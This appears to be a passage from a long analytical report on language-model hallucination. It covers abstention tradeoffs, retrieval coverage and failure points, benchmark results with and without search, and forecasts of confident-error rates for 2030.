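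Yona and colleagues simulated how many right answers a model has to withhold to make fewer errors. Their model gets 25% of questions wrong if it answers everything. With an AUROC of 0.71, it has to withhold 52% of its right answers to reduce its errors to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it has to withhold 28%. This share falls below 5% only when the AUROC is at least 0.95, which they regard as far beyond any method reported for this kind of question.

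One conjecture is that models may never be able to separate truth from error perfectly. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, most leading models answered almost every question and made many errors, while the cautious ones lost many right answers by declining to answer. No model combined high accuracy with few errors.

Gemini 4 Carbon seems to have moved some way into that gap. It is right on 59% of questions and wrong on 5%. Artificial Analysis doesn't report how it would do if it had to answer everything, but suppose it would get 75% right and 25% wrong, as in the simulation. Then it has withheld 16 of its 75 right answers, or about 22%, to reduce its errors to 5%, which is less than the 28% expected with an AUROC of 0.85. If it would get only 68% right, like Claude Fable 5.1, it would have withheld 14%, even though it had more errors to remove.

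Either way, Carbon's discrimination looks better than the published range, most of which comes from much older models. The tradeoff would be as severe as Yona and colleagues describe only if Carbon knew far more than any of its rivals without showing it in its answers. But AA-Omniscience may be an easier test of discrimination than some others, because a question about an unfamiliar name is easier to recognise as unanswerable than one about a half-learned fact.

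Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which it made models hallucinate more and abstain less. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra's summary score was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. The difference is too small to mean much, but it shows no benefit from the extra effort.

### Hedging instead of declining

Yona and colleagues prefer models to hedge rather than decline to answer, so that the user still gets a potentially useful answer. Hedging every answer the same way would be as useless as giving every answer 60% confidence, so the wording has to match the model's uncertainty about each answer.

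They call this faithful uncertainty, and they define it by whether the model would repeat its answer if asked again. "I'm confident" should mean that it probably would, and "I'm unsure" that it might well give a different answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so it clearly should have expressed doubt. This definition is appealing because it only requires a model's stated confidence to match how stable its answer is, not whether the answer is true.

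Recognising one's own uncertainty and acting on it is part of what psychologists call metacognition. Yona and colleagues think current models are poor at this but could improve considerably. They cite encouraging results from prompting, further training and reading models' internal activity.

Faithful uncertainty can't catch every error, though. A model that gives the same wrong year every time will express confidence in it. Yona and colleagues call these cases honest mistakes, and the only remedy they see is to teach the model more facts. How much hedging can help therefore depends on what share of a model's errors are stable, and whether that share grows as models get larger.

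### Are a larger model's errors harder to spot?

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models of increasing size on text made from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, so they knew exactly which facts each model had seen. For a given set of facts, larger models trained for longer made fewer errors. But reaching a 5% error rate on those facts took a model about ten times larger than usually recommended for the amount of training text.

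They also trained separate detectors to spot the models' false answers. Larger detectors did better on any given model, but larger models' errors were harder to detect. As a model improves, it presumably stops making the most obvious errors first, so those that remain look more like its correct answers.

This is consistent with Carbon's good result, because the models in the experiment had learned only to continue text, whereas developers can train an assistant to decline. But the experiment suggests that each further reduction in errors will be harder to achieve by abstention alone.

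Large models can also be confidently wrong about a fact that is in their training text. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Yuji Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a common fact can displace a similar but rarer one. This may be why the partly trained model gave Geoffrey Hinton as the winner of the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award, which he had won in another year. The year in the question may have been too weak a clue to override the strong connection between his famous name and the award.

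Zhang and colleagues found that such errors increased by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in how much more common the dominant fact was. Errors increased in the same way with model size, although larger models would be expected to make fewer if errors came only from missing facts. However, the researchers' tests deliberately set a common fact against a rarer one, and a larger model could do worse on those questions while making fewer errors overall.

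The bound based on singletons concerns facts that are absent from the text, so it doesn't cover overshadowing, in which a more common fact displaces the right one. Overshadowing may also produce the same wrong answer again and again, unlike an ordinary guess. A model with no information about a birthday, for example, may spread its probability over hundreds of dates and so give different answers on repeated attempts.

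Questions about founding years can produce both kinds of error, because a model can always offer a plausible year and the history of a town or college often includes several other prominent dates. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li reports wrong-answer rates of 37% to 47% on founding years. A better-trained model could learn to hedge or decline when its wrong answers vary from one attempt to the next, but if it gives the same wrong year every time, only a comparison with a reliable source will reveal the error.

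## How much of the remaining tail can retrieval cover?

Retrieval can supply that source. Software fetches documents at answer time, from the web or a private collection, and the model reads them before it replies. Learning a fact in training may take dozens of exposures, but retrieval needs only one page that gives it. (Built-in lookup tables such as Engram fetch learned parameters, not documents, so they can't supply a fact that never appeared in training.)

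### Where a rare fact can get lost

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year a village brass band was founded, and the only source is a scanned parish history. Retrieving the year takes five steps, and any of them can fail.

1. The model, or the software around it, decides whether to search. If the model already has a year and trusts it, it may answer straight away.
2. The model writes a query. If it leaves out the county, it may get results for a village of the same name elsewhere.
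3. A search engine ranks the pages in its index. The parish history may be missing from the index, or come below twenty pages about better-known bands.
4. The model reads the top results. It may see only a short extract, fail to open the scan, or take the year the band bought uniforms for the year it began.
5. The model writes its answer. If the page disagrees with the year in its weights, it has to choose between them.

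If each of the five steps works 95% of the time, all five work 77% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to 59%. These losses matter less for common facts, because dozens of pages give the same answer and the model probably has it stored anyway.

### The first tests

Kandpal and colleagues tested how well models use a relevant passage separately from how well a retriever finds one. They used the GPT-Neo family, open models with up to 20 billion parameters, and questions from Natural Questions. First they gave each model the 300 words of Wikipedia around the correct answer. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare facts, and models now did slightly better on questions with few relevant training documents than on those with many, the reverse of the usual pattern. People had also done better on the questions with few relevant documents, probably because questions about obscure subjects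 tend to be simple and the pages about them short.

Then they gave each model the three Wikipedia paragraphs ranked highest by BM25, a search method that scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives uncommon words more weight. Each model did better with these paragraphs than without them at every level of rarity, again with the largest gains on rare facts. But BM25 found the right paragraph slightly less often when the fact was rare. One likely reason is that fewer paragraphs mention such a fact, so the search has fewer chances to find one.

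These results are encouraging about how well models read retrieved pages, but every question in the test had its answer in Wikipedia. They show how retrieval handles facts that are rare in the training text but have a good page in the collection.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions with the number of Wikipedia page views for each question's subject. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), they report that retrieval helped a great deal with obscure subjects, where small models given retrieved documents beat far larger models without them. Retrieval could do harm with popular subjects, because misleading passages sometimes made a model miss questions it would have answered correctly from its weights. They got the best results by using page views to decide which questions needed retrieval.

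### One mention instead of a hundred

The collection a model retrieves from can also be too small. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024), Shao and colleagues built a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens and found that models kept improving on fact-heavy tests as the collection grew, with no obvious levelling off.

The earlier list of 10^12 facts, with frequencies proportional to 1/*k*, gives a rough estimate. With a text containing 150 billion mentions of facts, a model that needs 100 exposures to learn a fact leaves 35% of mentions uncovered. A perfect search of the same text would leave about 17%, the singleton rate, and a perfect search of a store with ten times as many mentions would leave about 9%.

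| | Questions in proportion to mentions | Questions spread evenly over all facts |
|---|---|---|
| Model that needs 100 exposures | 65% covered | 0.005% covered |
| Perfect search of the same text | 83% | 3% |
| Perfect search of ten times as much text | 91% | 18% |

So even flawless retrieval only halves the uncovered share of mentions at first, and each further gain needs a much larger store. On the even weighting, it multiplies coverage several hundred times and still misses most of the list. (The 3% is higher than the earlier count of 5.3 billion facts with an expected exposure count of at least 1, because many rarer facts also turn up once by luck.)

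Real coverage could be higher or lower than these numbers. A live search engine indexes pages that developers filtered out of the training text and pages written after training ended, but its ranking is far from perfect.

### Short questions with search switched on

On short factual questions, search now removes most of the errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking with web search, and 90% for the older GPT-4o Search Preview. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so 95.1% is close to the highest possible score. Without search, the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini scored only 22%.

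Google's FACTS benchmark has one part that models answer from their weights and another that they answer with search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores:

| Model | From weights alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two parts use different questions, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the gain from search. The gap between the best and worst models is more informative, at 46 points without search and 11 points with it. A model that has little stored knowledge or often declines to answer can make up most of the difference by looking things up.

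Search helps with biographies too. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking has an error rate of 3.7% without web browsing and 1.0% with it on FActScore, a test that breaks biographies into single claims.

A good model with search correctly answers at least nine in ten short questions whose answers are on open web pages. But SimpleQA's question writers had to support their answers with web pages, so the test leaves out facts that aren't on any page. Its answers are also single names, dates or numbers, which are the easiest kind to look up.

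### Real references, unsupported claims

HalluHard, a much harder test, has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three replies. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims in every reply.

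Fan and colleagues use another model as a judge. It splits a reply into individual claims, searches for each cited source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim fails if either check fails. In one example, a reply cites the SimpleQA paper correctly but describes its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the benchmark's creators required answers that don't change. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge checks the whole reply for invented packages or functions.

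The table gives the share of claims that failed, or of replies in the case of programming.

| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |

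Search cut the average failure rate by half for Claude Opus 4.5 and by a little under a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. It seems to have slightly raised the rate for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming. Each figure comes from at most 1,500 claims or 600 replies, so these rises of two or three points could easily be chance, but the falls on research papers and medical guidelines are too large to be.

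A claim that fails the check may still be true but absent from the cited source, so these rates aren't comparable to the hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with two human annotators on 97% of the checks for whether a source exists, but on only 88% of the checks for whether the source supports the claim. Both models are several releases old, so current ones probably do better.

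Search reduced faulty references much more than it reduced unsupported claims. On research papers, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 39% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell only to 30% for Claude and 52% for GPT, so most of the errors that remain with search are unsupported claims. Fan and colleagues explain that many papers are online mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model may have seen the title and abstract and filled in the rest. The researchers also noticed that Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources and GPT more research papers, so Claude's lower rate of unsupported claims may partly reflect sources that were easier to read.

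Readers can catch an invented reference quickly, because a search for it finds nothing. If a model attributes a made-up finding to a real paper, someone has to read the paper to notice. The same applies to cases cited in court. If lawyers' tools search properly, fake cases should become rarer, and judges may spend more of their time on real cases that don't support the argument.

Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first reply reappeared in later replies, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input.

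### When is the voter registration deadline?

Voting rules are a good real-world test of retrieval because they differ between places and change between elections, and official sites publish them. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR on a test of seven chatbots in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

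*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that 13.9% of chatbot answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Claude was wrong on one question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's fourth congressional district that were later than the real ones.

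McQue reported that Anthropic replied that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four (Google's Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews, and Perplexity) must have averaged an error rate of about 7%. All but Gemini are mainly search products, which fits the idea that reliable searching matters more here than stored knowledge, though four products from two companies are weak evidence. We also can't tell from the error rates which step failed. A chatbot can give a wrong deadline because it never searched, or because it found a page left over from the previous election.

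Like a SimpleQA question, a question about a registration deadline is short and has one right answer on a public website. But the answer changes and old copies of the page stay online, so the model has to find the current page for the right state or district.

### What search can't find

Many facts aren't on any page that retrieval could find. Nobody may have written down when a band first met, or the only record may be a minute book in someone's attic. Training can't teach a model these facts either, so retrieval has no advantage over it, and the only good answer is "I don't know."

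Other facts are on pages that the search tool can't read. Journals, newspapers and legal databases charge for access, and archives often hold scans with no searchable text. The PDF problem in HalluHard is a milder version of this. These losses are technically the easiest to recover, since a developer can pay for a licence or build a better file reader. They probably account for a large share of the losses in law and medicine, where the best sources cost money.

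Sparse sources are a harder problem. If forty pages give a statesman's birth date and one has a typing error, a model can use the date most of them give, but if only one page gives the brass band's founding year, the model has nothing to compare it with. A second page may only have copied the first. Even two independent sources may not settle the question if they disagree, as they did about the Pakistani medical college in Li's test. Retrieval at least lets the user see where the year came from.

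Shared names also cause trouble, as they did in Li's questions about computer scientists. When two scientists in the field share a name, a search for one returns pages about both, and a model may well combine one scientist's university with the other's papers. The better-known scientist usually ranks first, so the model misses facts about the lesser-known one.

Long answers take longer to check because each claim may need its own search and its own document. A reply to a research question in HalluHard contains about a dozen checkable claims. Two postgraduate students took around ten hours to check about 120 claims from ten replies by hand, or five minutes a claim. Software is much faster, but *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) reports that document retrieval typically adds between a few hundred milliseconds and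 several seconds per claim. For a report with 50 claims, retrieval would take between 15 seconds and a few minutes if the software checked them one at a time.

Vazhentsev and colleagues propose judging claims from the model's internal activity instead of from retrieved documents. This is fast, and it could identify doubtful claims to check with a search. But it again depends on how well a model's internal activity distinguishes facts it has learned from those it hasn't.

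### A model that thinks it knows doesn't search

Most chatbots search only some of the time, and the model often decides when. Yona and colleagues argue that search therefore solves the storage problem but creates a control problem. The model no longer has to store every fact, but it has to judge when it can answer correctly without searching. If it judges badly, it will search for facts it could have recalled and skip the search when its answer is wrong. It also has to judge how far to trust a page that contradicts its own answer.

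Real rates of guessing show how much could depend on this. On AA-Omniscience, without search, Gemini 4 Carbon gets 59% right and 5% wrong, and Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and 22% wrong. Suppose each model searches exactly when it would otherwise decline. Suppose also that a search leads to a right answer 85% of the time, a wrong one 5% of the time and no answer 10% of the time. (The searches are invented, and the few partly correct answers count as declined.)

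| | Questions searched | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, searching when unsure | 36% | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, searching when unsure | 10% | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| Either model, always searching | 100% | 85% | 5% | 10% |

With search, Claude Fable 5.1 loses its lead in accuracy and falls well behind, because it rarely searches when it needs to. Search doesn't reduce its errors, and a few mistaken searches add to them. Actual products may search far more readily, so the table isn't a forecast for either model. But it does suggest that when a model can search, searching at the right times can matter more than recalling more facts.

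This judgement is most likely to fail on rare facts. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and the same questions about invented ones. The models were more likely to guess, rather than decline to answer, when the work was real. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure title appears in the training text just often enough to prompt a guess, whereas an invented title doesn't appear at all. If so, a model is more likely to guess instead of searching when it has seen a fact a few times than when it has never seen it. GPT-5.2 declined to answer questions about the obscure works much more often with thinking switched on, so better judgement seems possible.

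Yona and colleagues' argument is largely theoretical, and the studies they cite mostly found that search agents search too much. That finding is compatible with their argument, because a model with a poor sense of its own knowledge could look up the capital of Norway and then answer from memory about the brass band. Tests that score only the final answer reward the wasted search and don't measure how often the model avoided an error by luck.

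### Why not always search?

A developer can have the software search before every reply, so that the decision to search doesn't depend on the model's own uncertainty. In the invented example, always searching cuts Claude Fable 5.1's wrong answers from 23% to 5%. This is a strong objection to the view that search makes self-knowledge more important, and it mostly holds for short questions.

Retrieval adds expense and delay. In the HalluHard experiments, the searches needed to check ten replies cost about 11 US cents, or roughly a cent per reply and a tenth of a cent per claim. At that price, a service that gives a billion replies a day would pay around $1 million a day for one search per reply, or $11 million to check a dozen claims in each. A company with its own search engine would pay less, but having a model read the results adds to the cost. Users also wait longer, including the many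 who asked for a poem or a piece of code and may not need a search.

Always searching can also lower accuracy. In the table it leaves both models at 85%, below the 90% that Gemini 4 Carbon reaches by searching only when unsure, because the example assumes that a failed search overrides a correct answer from the model's weights. Mallen and colleagues found real cases of this among questions on popular subjects. Newer models may be better at ignoring a bad page, but to do so they need some estimate of how reliable their own answers are. Always searching therefore moves the need for self-knowledge from deciding whether to search to resolving conflicts between a page and the model's weights.

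A cheaper compromise is to trigger the search with something other than the model's confidence. Mallen and colleagues used page views. A developer could also require a search for certain topics, such as election dates, court cases and drug doses. Yona and colleagues regard such fixed rules as crude, since the software around the model has to decide from the question alone whether the model needs help. A rule based on page views would also miss rare facts about famous subjects. But a developer can predict and correct a rule's errors, and a needless search for an election date costs a fraction of a cent.

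Long answers still take more work to cover with retrieval. One search at the start supplies a few pages, and the model then writes dozens of claims, some based on those pages and some on its weights. To catch a confident error in the thirtieth claim, the software has to search again for that claim, or the model has to flag the claim as uncertain.

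## How far could the region of confident error shrink by 2030?

Forecasts about hallucination have a mixed record, partly because few forecasters said which questions they meant or how many wrong answers they would accept.

### What people predicted in 2023

In June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the problem of hallucinations would be in a "much, much better place" in a year and a half to two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2023).

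The deadline therefore fell between December 2024 and June 2025. Altman was right that models would improve. Li routinely asks new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up names for its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly named 19 challenges from the 2023 contest. But people kept talking about hallucinations. OpenAI published its own explanation of them a few months after the deadline, and judges dealt with hundreds of AI-invented citations in 2025.

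Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, predicted in the same month that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz recounts in *AI gets accurate* that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against this. Marcus later complained that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" still allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time.

That threshold lets us check the prediction. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, missed it by a wide margin on AA-Omniscience, where they answered 40% and 33% of questions wrongly. But GPT-5-thinking with web search got at most 5% of SimpleQA questions wrong, and even without search, only about 4% of its claims in biographies were false. Suleyman's prediction held for well-documented subjects and for short questions with search, but not for rare facts that a model has to recall from its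 weights.

The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien that the problem "isn't fixable". Bender also predicted that the remaining errors would probably concern obscure matters, where readers are less likely to notice them. That prediction has held up very well, but Bender's claim that models are right only by chance has not, because the models' internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better than chance.

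Traders on the play-money prediction market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* at one point put the chance at 8%. They were right to be doubtful, but the market didn't define what error rate would count as "fixed". A useful forecast for 2030 needs to specify a test and an error rate.

### How fast are models growing?

*Trends in AI*, a set of charts from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year. Four more years at that pace, to December 2030, would multiply it by 625.

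That pace probably can't last, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If a company started with an eighth of the total, and its use grew 5-fold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would need all of the world's AI computing power after three years. If training computation grew only as fast as chip sales, it would increase 39-fold by the end of 2030.

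Additional computation goes toward both larger models and more text. In the quantization model with *a* = 0.24, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 17 times as much text, and so about 170 times the computation. By the same rule, 39 times the computation would allow about five times the parameters, and 625 times would allow about 18 times. Recent growth falls within that range. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters in 2022, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion in 2026, about nine times as many.

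Developers may also spend the computation on more training text instead of larger models. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that running models for users became a large expense after ChatGPT became popular, which gave developers a reason to train smaller models on more text. Llama 3 70B is the same size as Llama 2 70B but took far more computation to train. Hardware also limits model size. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects that companies relying on Nvidia won't have most of the machines they need for the next step in model size until 2029.

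On the other hand, total size can grow faster than computation. Nesov argues in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that the cost of running a mixture-of-experts model depends mostly on its active parameters and on the memory it needs for each token of context. Developers therefore have little reason to keep total size much below what their hardware can hold. Since total size seems to matter more for facts, this growth should help with rare ones.

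Text may be the tighter constraint. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investor's report that relays Epoch AI's data, reports that training sets grew by 260% a year (a factor of 3.6) over fifteen years. Four more years at that rate would turn 30 trillion tokens into about 5 quadrillion, roughly five novels for every person alive. Much of the increase would have to be repeated or machine-written text, which adds exposures only to facts that someone has already recorded.

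### Efficiency helps reasoning more than facts

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have driven recent gains in capability more than additional computation has. In a reply to backslashN on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations, because Kaplan said only "most".

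A modest amount of computation doesn't necessarily mean a small model. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so with 30 trillion tokens, 10^26 operations are enough for about 560 billion active parameters:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.6 × 10^11 active parameters

If one parameter in eight is active, the model has about 4.4 trillion in total, which is a lot of room for facts.

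Still, Kaplan's disclosure matters for the tail because it shows that better algorithms can raise test scores with almost no change in pretraining loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for three OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have pretraining losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. Most of these gains came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

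This kind of training can help a model recall facts it has stored and teach it to decline, but it adds few new facts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared, as it did in the two years before. That acceleration doesn't show that models are learning rare facts faster.

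If the Densing Law held for four more years, a model could match today's reasoning scores with about 13,000 times fewer parameters. But on Li's factual questions, models of constant size gained 0.13 points a month. At that rate, they would gain about 6 points in four years, as much as a model gains from being 2.5 times larger. At the upper end of Li's confidence interval, the gain would match that of a model about 10 times larger, and at the lower end, scores would fall slightly.

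The room that efficiency can free for facts is also limited. Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those for procedures such as reasoning, and those for language itself. Better methods shrink the last two and leave more space for facts. Smith and colleagues compared the rate at which recall improves within three model families to an idealised rate. The result suggests that models use roughly half their capacity for things other than facts. If so, freeing all of that capacity would give facts only about twice as much room. The idealised rate rests on assumptions they couldn't test, so the estimate is rough.

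However, a developer who saves computation can use it to train a larger model. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 had the same effect as about tripling the computation. By the rule above, that would allow about 1.6 times the parameters, with training text to match, and would raise the score on Li's test by 3 or 4 points.

### Has pretraining sped up?

Pretraining now seems to be improving faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's pretraining losses. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives them as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since.

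Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that little changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Jakub Pachocki thinks another burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

That makes a large advance in stored knowledge by 2030 more plausible than it looked in 2025. But OpenAI measured these losses on a small sample of its own program code, and a model can get much better at predicting code without learning any founding years. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the curve's shape is partly an artifact of the measurement. The same chart for encyclopaedia articles on obscure subjects would be much better evidence of progress on rare facts.

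### Three sizes of future model

The scenarios below use effective parameters, meaning the number of parameters that a model of today's design would need to hold the same number of facts. Larger models, better storage such as lookup tables, and rewritten training text can all increase this number. Together, size and efficiency could plausibly increase it 3-fold to 30-fold by the end of 2030, and 10-fold is a reasonable middle estimate. In the quantization model, a 30-fold increase would take about 2,000 times the computation, so it probably requires keeping most parameters inactive or a large gain in efficiency.

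In this example, today's model answers 65% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly, as Claude Opus 5.5 does, and misses the other 35%. The first two rules in the table shrink that 35% according to the power law. The third adds Li's 15.9 points to the 65% for each tenfold increase.

| Effective parameters | Unlearned share left, *a* = 0.24 | Unlearned share left, *a* = 0.083 | Points gained, log-linear | Resulting accuracy under the three rules |
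|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 77% | 91% | 8 | 73%, 68%, 73% |
| 10 times | 58% | 83% | 16 | 80%, 71%, 81% |
| 30 times | 44% | 75% | 23 | 85%, 74%, 88% |

Multiplying the remaining misses by a hallucination rate gives the confident-error share. The ranges cover all three rules.

| Effective parameters | Hallucination rate 50% | Hallucination rate 10% | Hallucination rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
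| Today | 17.5% | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 3 times | 13% to 16% | 2.7% to 3.2% | 1.1% to 1.3% |
| 10 times | 10% to 14% | 1.9% to 2.9% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 30 times | 6% to 13% | 1.2% to 2.6% | 0.5% to 1.1% |

A model no larger than today's makes fewer confident errors than one 30 times larger if it guesses on 10% of the questions it misses and the larger model guesses on half of those it misses. The smaller model also answers fewer questions correctly, so someone who can check the answers might still prefer the larger one.

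### What it would take to match better abstention with scale

If the model with 65% accuracy cut its hallucination rate from 50% to 5%, its confident-error share would fall tenfold:

35% × 50% = 17.5%
35% × 5% = 1.75%

Getting the same result at a constant hallucination rate of 50% would require cutting the unlearned share tenfold, from 35% to 3.5%. That would take about 15,000 times as many parameters if *a* is 0.24 (10^(1/0.24)), and about a trillion times as many if *a* is 0.083.

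Li's straight line gives a far smaller estimate, reaching 96.5% accuracy with only about 100 times the parameters. But it would pass 100% at about 160 times, so it must flatten before then. An S-shaped curve that is as steep at its midpoint as Li's line would need about 17,000 times the parameters. This agrees with the first estimate largely by coincidence, but it suggests that the last few points of accuracy will require a very large increase in parameters.

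The comparison slightly favors caution over scale, because a model that declines more often also withholds some right answers. Suppose it withholds 22% of them, as Gemini 4 Carbon may do. Accuracy then falls from 65% to 51%, and a hallucination rate of 5% gives a confident-error share of about 2.5%, which is still a sevenfold improvement. To get back to 65% while withholding the same proportion, the model would need about 14 times the parameters under the log-linear rule, or 22 times with *a* at 0.24. Scale is a reasonable way to recover the accuracy lost to caution, but it is a poor substitute for caution in reducing confident errors.

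How often models abstain has also changed much faster than their size. OpenAI nearly halved the hallucination rate between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while no developer has made its models 15,000 times larger between two releases.

### Which assumptions matter most

The middle scenario assumes 10 times the effective parameters, *a* = 0.24 and a hallucination rate of 10%, which gives a confident-error share of 2.0%. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

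| Assumption | Values tried | Confident-error share |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 4% to 50% | 0.8% to 10% |
| Growth in effective parameters | 30 times to 3 times | 1.5% to 2.7% |
| Value of *a* | 0.24 to 0.083 | 2.0% to 2.9% |
| Accuracy today | 68% to 59% | 1.8% to 2.4% |

The hallucination rate matters most by far. Uncertainty about the Zipf exponent matters much less for a tenfold increase than for the enormous increases needed to halve the tail. Smith and colleagues also provide some support for the higher value of *a*. They measured a Zipf exponent of 1.23 across 65,026 topics in a database of scholarly work, close to the 1.24 that Michaud and colleagues found inside a small model. But they measured topics rather than facts, and the exponent ranged from about 1 for broad fields to 3 or 4 for niche ones.

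The calculation makes three other assumptions that are harder to vary in the table. The first two are that an exponent for text and a slope from Li's questions both apply to AA-Omniscience, although the gain from scale depends heavily on how a test's questions were chosen. The third is that the training text grows along with the model. If it doesn't, the gains will probably be at the lower end.

It also treats accuracy and guessing as independent, which is probably too optimistic. Some wrong answers are too stable for a model to detect. If these made up 2% of all answers, a model with 80% accuracy could never have a hallucination rate below 10%. Better abstention will therefore help less and less as the easily detected guesses disappear.

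### A forecast for December 2030

These forecasts are judgements informed by the calculations, and each range is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true figure. They assume the typical flagship model from a leading developer, answering questions as hard as today's. Test designers will probably replace easy questions, as Artificial Analysis already has, so scores published in 2030 may show much less progress than a rerun of the current questions would.

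| Use | Recent figure | Forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions without search | 17% wrong | 3% | 1% to 10% |
| Short questions with search, answer on an open page | up to 5% wrong | 2% | 0.5% to 5% |
| Long answers with search and citations | 30% to 38% of claims fail | 8% | 3% to 20% |
| The rarest facts in Li's test, without search | perhaps 9% to 47% wrong | 10% | 3% to 30% |

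Without search, the forecast assumes an accuracy of about 78% and a hallucination rate of about 12%, near Gemini 4 Carbon's current rate. The 17% is the median for the five models measured in autumn 2026. Google has shown that a leading model can guess rarely, and rankings have begun to penalise guessing, so most other developers will probably follow within four years. The most accurate models still guess on more than half of the questions they don't answer correctly, and the main risk is that developers won't think this worth fixing, perhaps because they decide that search makes the problem unimportant.

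Models that can search have little room to improve on short questions about stable facts, because faulty answer keys account for much of the recorded 5% error rate. The range extends upwards because ordinary products don't always search, and when they do, they don't always find the current page. In October 2026, chatbots got about 14% of questions about voting logistics wrong.

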